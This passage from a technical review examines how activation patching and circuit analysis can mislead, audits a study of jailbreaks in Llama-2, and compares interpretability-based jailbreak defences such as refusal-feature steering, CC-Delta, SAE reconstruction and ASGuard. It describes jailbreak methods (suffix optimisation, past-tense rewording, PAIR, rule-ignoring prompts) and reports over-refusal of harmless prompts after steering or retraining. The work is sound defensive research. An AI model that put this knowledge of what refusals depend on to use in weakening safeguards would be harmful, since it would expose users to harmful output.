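Backup components are harder to find than extra voters because some of them contribute little until another component fails. Wang and colleagues listed eight backup heads in GPT-2 small, four of which behave like the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by the effect of restoring each one in the source run, and again by the effect of removing it from the base run. Those four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th when restored but between 15th and 128th when removed, so a search that only removes heads could easily miss some of them.

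The researchers also measured how the effect of removing a head changes once the name movers are disabled. Positive numbers mean that the head helps the model choose the correct name:

| Head | Name movers active | Name movers disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 | −1.25 | 0.27 |

Head 10.2 becomes about six times as important, and the other two switch from harming the model's performance to helping it. However, three of the four heads that resemble name movers have about the same effect either way, so they seem to work alongside the name movers rather than take over from them.

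Measuring heads one at a time can't reveal these differences, so researchers have to disable heads in groups. Even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, so they need some idea of which heads share a function before they start.

### Effects that cancel

Effects can also be hidden in an average when a patch raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues used a difference between two averages to measure their circuit, which has this weakness.

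Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. If one route adds 2 to the refusal score and another subtracts 2, replacing both leaves the score unchanged, so both appear unimportant under path patching. A jailbreak that blocks only the first route would still lower the score by 2. This is one reason Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues limit their claims to the distribution of inputs they tested.

### Patches that open an inactive route

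Sometimes a patch changes the model's output through a route that the patch created. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found this problem when patching a single direction within a component's activation (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). Researchers often find such directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's output in the intended way.

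Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small network that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the two activations differ by (4, 0, 4). Patching the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, adds only the part of this difference along that direction, (2, 2, 0), to the base activation (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged.

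They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, at the final token in layer 8, and measured how far the preference for the correct name fell. Patching the whole MLP layer strengthened the preference by 8 percent, but patching a direction that DAS had found in that layer reduced it by 46.7 percent. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. Without that part, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, and by 127.5 percent after a similar correction. (Anything above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

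Such directions could be common. The MLP layer's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so their input can change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the layer's output.

### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test can reject a correct explanation. They apply it to the third unit of the small network, whose direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction would count as an illusion under this test.

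That calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, however, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling the remainder to length 1 to make the problem worse, but it brings the output to 5. The misleading direction then also gives 5, because the two directions have the same remainder once rescaled. With or without rescaling, the test fails to single out the correct direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that rotating the hidden layer can swap the directions' roles, but they argue that real models are different because such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

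The two groups also disagree about the result in GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components often perform a task together, so a component that shifts the difference halfway is still significant. Whichever group is right, the mismatch with the whole-layer patch was a warning sign.

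Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose this comparison as a general check. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction. In a movie-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input.

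Much of this excess comes from the training, because the usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. This is a reason for some caution even about the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Patching that direction reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, whereas patching the whole residual stream reduced it by only 123.6 percent.

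*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike those the network normally has. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways, with effects that seem to confirm a hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases where the harmful interventions are known, so researchers can test methods for detecting them.

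### Interactions that single patches miss

Patching whole components avoids problems with learned directions, but patching them one at a time still leaves a gap. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain this gap in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* using a head A whose output feeds a later head B.

As an invented example, let a and b be the outputs of the two heads. Both are 0 in the base run, and B normally copies A, so b = a. Two hypotheses about the model's output y are:

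separate effects: y = a + b

interaction: y = a + b + a(b − a)

| Intervention | a | b | y with separate effects | y with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A and let B respond | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A and hold B at its base value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The first two rows are ordinary single patches, and the hypotheses agree on both. They would agree for any other replacement values too, because the extra term is zero whenever a is 0 or b equals a.

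How much single patches can miss in this way depends on the connection between the heads. Kadu and colleagues prove that if the connection is linear, as here, single patches leave undetermined 30.0 percent of the dimensions of the space of formulas of up to third degree. With five components instead of two, the figure is 71.4 percent. If the connection is a softmax, no such term can go completely undetected.

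The researchers then examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Single patches always gave some information about interactions of this kind, but often not much. In 171 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both layers were patched together as it was with single patches. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger than for 95 percent of random directions. These figures measure how well an experiment could detect an interaction, not how often interactions exist. The researchers settled on the analysis after inspecting the data.

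To measure an interaction directly, they use a four-point test:

change in B's effect = y(both patched) − y(A patched, B held) − y(B patched) + y(neither patched)

In the example, this formula gives 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 0 for separate effects and 6 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 3 for the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a similar formula for a component and the rest of the network, but here it applies to two chosen heads.

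Kadu and colleagues applied the test to the S-inhibition and name mover heads in GPT-2 small, in 31 runs separate from the 185. Each run covered one pair of heads on one prompt, with 256 combinations of replacement outputs. Changing the S-inhibition head changed the name mover's effect by a median of 2.62 percent of its typical size. An effect measured with a single patch therefore stays about the same when the S-inhibition head changes, at least in a typical run. Individual combinations deviated more, and the largest deviation in each run had a median of 17.4 percent.

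When the researchers repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts, the change met the size limits they had set in advance. They could not resolve the planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task, because most of those heads' effects were too close to numerical noise.

The result is reassuring but narrow. S-inhibition heads normally affect name movers by changing where those heads attend, and the test excludes this route because it sets the name mover's output by hand. This may be why Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much larger interactions in the same circuit.

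### Changing circuits and known mechanisms

If a circuit is the real cause, it should still work when researchers change the prompts, even if a search on the new prompts returns a different circuit. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, circuits found on rare and common tokens looked different but were largely interchangeable. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and ignoring it to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, and the circuits differed in both structure and function. For any one task, the researchers suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

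The same exchange would be useful for jailbreaks. If analyzing two attacks identifies different circuits, testing each circuit on the other attack would help show whether the model really fails in two ways.

Models with known mechanisms allow a stricter check. Geng and colleagues took ten small models of this kind and replaced parts of each correct circuit with other components, keeping its size the same. The altered circuit sometimes got a better faithfulness score than the correct one. On one task, this happened in 1.1 percent of comparisons when the signals outside the circuit came from other prompts, but in 71.7 percent when they were set to zero. When altered circuits scored better with zeroed signals, they matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the correct circuits did.

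Models with known mechanisms can also be too easy a test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 transformers compiled from short programs and found practically no interactions in 99 of them. A method that works on such models may still fail on models whose components compensate for one another.

### Auditing a study of jailbreaks

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, from July 2026, shows why these tests matter. The study used 30 pairs of prompts for Llama-2-7B-Chat, each containing an attack and a harmless request. Four attacks succeeded, and success correlated with larger changes to the paths through the first six layers (r = 0.461, p = 0.010). The study concludes that successful jailbreaks reroute the model's computation around its safety mechanisms.

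The choice of prompts makes this hard to establish. Some of the harmless requests share the attack's opening topic, but the prompts don't include the harmful request without the jailbreak. The graphs would probably differ even if the attacker had asked the harmful question directly, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of its subject.

The rerouting score also captures changes other than rerouting. It is the average relative change in weight across the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph, so a path that weakens raises the score even if the signal doesn't take another route.

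All four successes were among the 11 attacks that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful one by association. The other 19, such as role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, failed. Within the group of 11, the four successes had the four highest scores, which had a 1 in 330 probability of happening by chance. This is the study's best evidence, but the group was not fixed in advance. The study's keyword rules had put one of the successes in another category, and the researchers added it to the group after noting its similar structure, its success and its high score.

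An appendix reports a larger sample of 500 further pairs, with 42 successful attacks, but it provides no evidence for or against the correlation. The rerouting score was exactly zero for every pair because the two prompts in each were on unrelated topics, so their graphs shared no paths to compare.

Another appendix extends the analysis of the original 30 pairs from 6 layers to 16. The correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258), and the new scores were almost unrelated to the old ones (r = −0.06). The study attributes this to poor transcoders in layers 3 and 5 to 10. But the main analysis also included layers 3 and 5, whose transcoders explained only 21 and 44 percent of the variance, although the study elsewhere reports more than 98 percent for every layer. Without the error terms, the average KL divergence from the original model rose from 0.0014 to 47, so the features alone were far from reproducing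 the model.

The text also overstates how much the rerouting score stands out by calling it the only one of four measures whose confidence interval excludes zero. In the accompanying table, the intervals for two other measures also exclude zero.

The only causal test removed three newly active features in each successful attack, and this never restored a refusal. Many features may share the effect, as the study suggests. It is equally possible that the three features never mattered, since the researchers chose them by how active they were rather than by their effect on the output. The abstract nevertheless states that targeted interventions improve robustness. It also mentions several models, although all the attack experiments used only one.

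In this small sample, successful attacks changed the early paths more than failed ones did, but the results don't show that these changes caused the jailbreaks. Testing that would require pairing each attack with the plain, refused version of the same request and patching the supposedly rerouted paths, with random paths as controls.

### A reporting checklist

A study that claims to have located the cause of a failure should report:

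- how the two prompts in each pair differ, apart from the behaviour under study
- how many components and measures the researchers tried, and which choices they made after seeing the results
- the effects of patching in both directions, and of patching components together where they might interact or replace one another
- the effect of patching the whole activation, next to that of any direction or feature within it
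- the effect of the same intervention on random components in the same layers
- the reconstruction error of any dictionary, in every layer used
- the number of successful and failed attacks, with separate results for each attack type
- results on new prompts and on at least one type of attack that played no part in the search
- every attempted repair, including those that failed

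## Using a located cause to repair the model

A repair based on a located cause has to compete with methods that need no such knowledge. A developer can train the model on more refusals, add a safety reminder to the prompt or block suspicious prompts with a separate filter. Researchers who have located a cause can use it in several other ways:

| Repair | What changes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steering dictionary features | The strength of chosen features while the model runs | Damage to unrelated abilities |
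| Strengthening or damping components | How much chosen heads or neurons contribute | The components also do useful work |
| Passing activations through an SAE | The reconstruction replaces the activation | Loss of information the model needs |
| Training on the diagnosed weakness | The model's weights | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Monitoring the located signal | Nothing until the signal appears | Attacks that hide the signal |

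The same knowledge can help attackers, because it shows what a model's refusals depend on.

### The cost of strengthening a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried the simplest repair on Microsoft's small chat model Phi-3 Mini. They listed the dictionary features that were active during a single refusal, picked the one that most increased refusals and held it at a strength of 10 or 12 on every prompt. The table compares this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before answering. All figures are percentages.

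| Measure | Unchanged | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Successful attacks over several turns | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The system prompt stopped more of the attacks that build up over a conversation than the feature did, with almost no loss of ability. But it also caused more refusals than the feature did on a second set of safe prompts.

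The steered model got more of the benchmark questions wrong, though it didn't refuse any of them, and on multiple-choice questions it chose answer C much more often than the others. To test whether refusal was to blame, O'Brien and colleagues strengthened a feature for philosophy instead. This did similar and sometimes greater damage, so the problem seems to be holding a feature at a high value, whatever it represents.

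Strengthening a model's refusal signal may leave its tendency to answer intact. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes two sets of features. After the model begins its answer, the method identifies the features that most support that beginning and sets them to zero. It also strengthens features that are more active in refusals than in other answers.

They tested this on 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. Harmful answers fell from 90.3 to 26.3 percent, and refusals rose from 3.7 to 63.7 percent. With their version of O'Brien and colleagues' method, 65.0 percent of outputs were harmful, only 2.3 percent were refusals, and 19.0 percent were too degraded to use. If they had counted only harmful answers, those degraded outputs would have counted as successes.

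REINS also had side effects, including a drop from 50.0 to 45.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ding and colleagues removed most of these side effects with a gate that turns steering on only if the prompt's dictionary features resemble those of harmful prompts. MMLU-Pro returned to 49.9 percent, and harmful answers stayed at 26.7 percent.

However, a gate that reliably detects harmful prompts could trigger a fixed refusal without any steering. The gate may also miss jailbreaks that stop the model from detecting the harm. In Google DeepMind's tests, ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than dictionary features did. The main REINS results are also for a base model that rarely refused even before steering, so they show that steering can create refusals, but not that it can restore ones that a jailbreak has suppressed.

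### CC-Delta: comparing a request with and without its jailbreak

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, choose features by how a jailbreak changes the model's activations on the harmful request. Their method, CC-Delta, needs jailbreaks that contain the original request word for word:

1. Run the plain request and its jailbroken version, and average each feature's strength over the request's own tokens, ignoring the text around them.
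2. Subtract the jailbroken average from the plain one.
3. Discard features that differ in more than 95 percent of pairs, since these probably reflect the jailbreak's format. Of the rest, keep those that shift consistently in one direction, using a statistical test that corrects for the number of features.
4. Rank these features by their median shift divided by its standard deviation, and select the top n.
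5. While the model runs, add each selected feature's average shift back to the activations, multiplied by a chosen strength α.

If a jailbreak lowers a feature from 3 to 1 on average, the shift is 2, and with α = 1.5 CC-Delta adds 3 units of that feature. The reconstruction error stays in place. Since the decoder only adds up directions, the whole intervention amounts to adding one fixed vector:

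h′ = h + α × (sum over selected features of average shift × feature direction)

The dictionary is therefore needed only to choose this vector, not while the model runs. Dense steering, the closest alternative, adds the entire average difference between the activations for plain and jailbroken prompts.

Assogba and colleagues tested four chat models with 808 harmful requests and 13 types of jailbreak. They selected features using five of these types, which put fixed text around the request. The other eight included six that reword the request and one, PAIR, that revises its prompts based on the model's replies.

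The table shows results for the 12 types other than PAIR. The first number is safety, 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies. The second is usefulness, the average of scores for general knowledge, following instructions and fluency. For each method, the researchers chose the safest setting at which none of these three scores fell by more than 10 points.

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Dense steering |
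|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 60.4 / 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 67.4 / 84.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 57.3 / 80.8 |

CC-Delta was clearly better than dense steering on Llama and Qwen, and about equal on Gemma-2-9B. On attack types absent from training, it did better on all four models. Pushing its safety score to about 99 made the models useless, with fluency between 0 and 20 out of 100.

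On Llama, leaving out either selection step, the token matching or the statistical test, gave a worse balance of safety and usefulness. Adding token matching to dense steering stopped it from improving safety at all. These results are some of the better evidence that dictionaries have a practical use. Good results usually required tens to hundreds of features, which may partly explain why a single refusal feature worked poorly in Phi-3 Mini.

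### A defence that doesn't explain the jailbreak

All 25 of the highest-ranked features in Llama were weaker under the jailbreak, and 19 of them were inactive on the request's tokens in every jailbroken training prompt. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates, rather than by activating new ones.

The features' descriptions don't show what is suppressed. The top feature concerns legal limits on free speech, which might be relevant, but others supposedly represent musicians, healthy drinks and Java code. CC-Delta never uses these descriptions, so its success doesn't confirm any of them.

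The 11 features ranked just below the top one also have almost the same average strength on plain requests, between 10.8 and 11.1. This would be an odd coincidence if they represented separate concepts, so they may all respond to something the plain prompts share, such as the position of the request, which changes when other text surrounds it. Putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreak texts would help test this. If the same features disappeared, they would probably have little to do with harm.

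### Passing activations through a dictionary

A dictionary can also serve as a defence without anyone selecting features. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the residual stream at one middle layer with its SAE reconstruction, which discards the reconstruction error. They tested this defence on six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters against GCG and BEAST, which also optimises suffixes.

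When the attacker optimised suffixes against the version under test, the SAE lowered the median attack success rate from 55.0 to 19.05 percent for GCG and from 19.35 to 9.7 percent for BEAST. Results for individual models show a more complicated picture. The table gives attack success rates for GCG and for plain harmful requests, in percent:

| Model | GCG, no SAE | GCG made for the original model, with SAE | GCG made for the SAE version, with SAE | Plain request, no SAE | Plain request, with SAE |
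|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2 | 7.1 | 23.9 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3 | 9.2 | 38.1 | 29.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 27B | 74.8 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 52.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama 8B | 49.5 | 22.5 | 14.2 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama 70B | 43.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 | 21.6 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 9.6 | 16.1 | 48.6 | 16.1 |

On the Gemma models and Mistral, attackers who adapted to the SAE regained some of their success. On the Llama models, adapted suffixes did worse than suffixes made for the original model, and even worse than no suffix. An attacker could leave the suffix out, so these low numbers suggest that the optimisation failed rather than that the model had become that robust. Saiyed and colleagues found that the SAE made the optimisation stagnate. They argue that it changes the representation rather than just hiding useful gradients, but the Llama results cast some doubt on this. The SAE also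 made Llama 8B answer more harmful requests that had no suffix.

Sparser dictionaries gave more protection. In Gemma 9B, suffixes made for the original model succeeded 0.9 percent of the time with about 11 active features per token, and 21.2 percent with about 310. But sparser dictionaries usually discard more of the activation, and the study includes no benchmark of general ability. Adding random errors as large as the discarded part would test whether the protection comes from the sparse features or from any disturbance of that size.

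The average success rate of existing jailbreak prompts fell from 23.2 to 16.0 percent when measured with one classifier, but only from 44.8 to 41.4 percent when measured with another.

### Retraining around the located heads

Changing attention heads while the model runs has had mixed results. Weakening the hijacking of attention by suffixes at least halved attack success with little harm, but removing heads from toxicity classifiers could also remove their ability to detect toxicity. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, use located heads to guide training instead. They studied a jailbreak that puts requests in the past tense:

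1. Use EAP-IG to find heads that appear in the circuits for successful attacks but not in those for failed ones.
2. Train scaling factors for these heads' outputs so that the model refuses the attacks.
3. Train the whole model on refusals with the scaling in place, then remove the scaling.

Removing the located heads lowered attack success by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads, so the located heads contribute to the failure. The table compares the full method, ASGuard, with ordinary training in which 30 percent of the examples were refusals. All figures are percentages, listed first for the original model, then after ordinary training, then after ASGuard. The harmless prompts come from a test set of prompts designed to look harmful.

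| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42, 3, 8 | 28.9, 80.3, 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51, 0, 8 | 12.9, 98.5, 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38, 0, 19 | 70.5, 94.9, 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28, 8, 9 | 43.5, 91.8, 69.2 |

ASGuard stopped fewer attacks than ordinary training but caused fewer unnecessary refusals. On Park and colleagues' combined score, it beat the better of two ordinary training mixes on Llama and OLMo, tied on Qwen and lost on Gemma. This is modest evidence that locating the heads helped. The repair does not seem precise, though, because Qwen's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 12.9 to 70.5 percent.

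Comparisons like this also depend on how well the researchers tuned the ordinary method. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) corrected flaws in earlier implementations of fine-tuning, which had long been considered a weak baseline for changing facts in a model, and chose by experiment which parts of the model to train. It found that fine-tuning then outperformed the specialised methods.

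Another difficulty is that circuits can move during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging sentiment. Attention components shifted much more than MLP components, even on a task the model already did well. Training only the components in the original circuit may therefore freeze others that the model would have come to use. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) reports better results from predicting which components will matter after training than from locating them beforehand. ASGuard partly avoids this problem because it trains the whole model.

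A diagnosis can also improve the training data. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) linked fragile refusals in a small OLMo-2 model (about 1 billion parameters) to training examples that nearly all began the same way. This concentrated the refusal signal in a few directions. More varied openings could spread the signal out, so that removing one direction would be less likely to disable refusals. This repair needs no change to the running model, but the evidence comes from only one model.

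### Judging a repair

A repair should work against unseen attacks and attackers who adapt to it. If an adapted attack succeeds less often than a plain request, as happened on the Llama models with an SAE, researchers should try a stronger attack before crediting the defence.

Tests for unnecessary refusals should include harmless prompts that look harmful. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes training a model to refuse even when the refusal direction has been disrupted, and reports that it refused at most 0.1 percent of MMLU questions. Scherbakov and colleagues found refusals on at most 0.6 percent of ordinary instructions when they steered against the directions that suffixes shift. These are useful minimum checks, but exam questions and everyday instructions seldom resemble harmful requests, and ASGuard's results show that the refusal rate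 can be much higher on harmless prompts that do.

General ability also needs several measures, because a study that uses only one can miss most of the damage. At the settings in the CC-Delta table, general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points on every model, but instruction-following scores fell by about 7 to 9 points.

A repair should also be compared with simple defences. On Llama, a safety reminder in the prompt gave a safety score of 77.3 with no notable loss of usefulness, better than CC-Delta's 74.1. Assogba and colleagues also tested a prompt filter, OpenAI's Moderation API. The table shows safety scores, with the limit on how far any usefulness score could fall in brackets:

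| Model | Fixed attacks: CC-Delta (10) | Fixed attacks: filter | PAIR: no defence | PAIR: CC-Delta (10) | PAIR: CC-Delta (25) | PAIR: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.3 | 82.2 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 39.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 | 84.3 | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 | 82.5 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.4 | 78.9 | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 39.4 |

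With the loss limited to 10 points, the filter was safer in every case. Against PAIR, CC-Delta was safer than the filter on three of the four models, but only when the researchers accepted a loss of up to 25 points. PAIR uses only the model's replies, so an attacker with access to the model's internals might do better against CC-Delta.

The comparison may make the filter look better than it is, because the researchers assumed that the filter doesn't reduce the model's usefulness and didn't count harmless prompts it might block. A developer can use both methods, so the practical question is whether CC-Delta would stop many of the attacks that get past a filter, and how much less useful CC-Delta would make the model for ordinary users.
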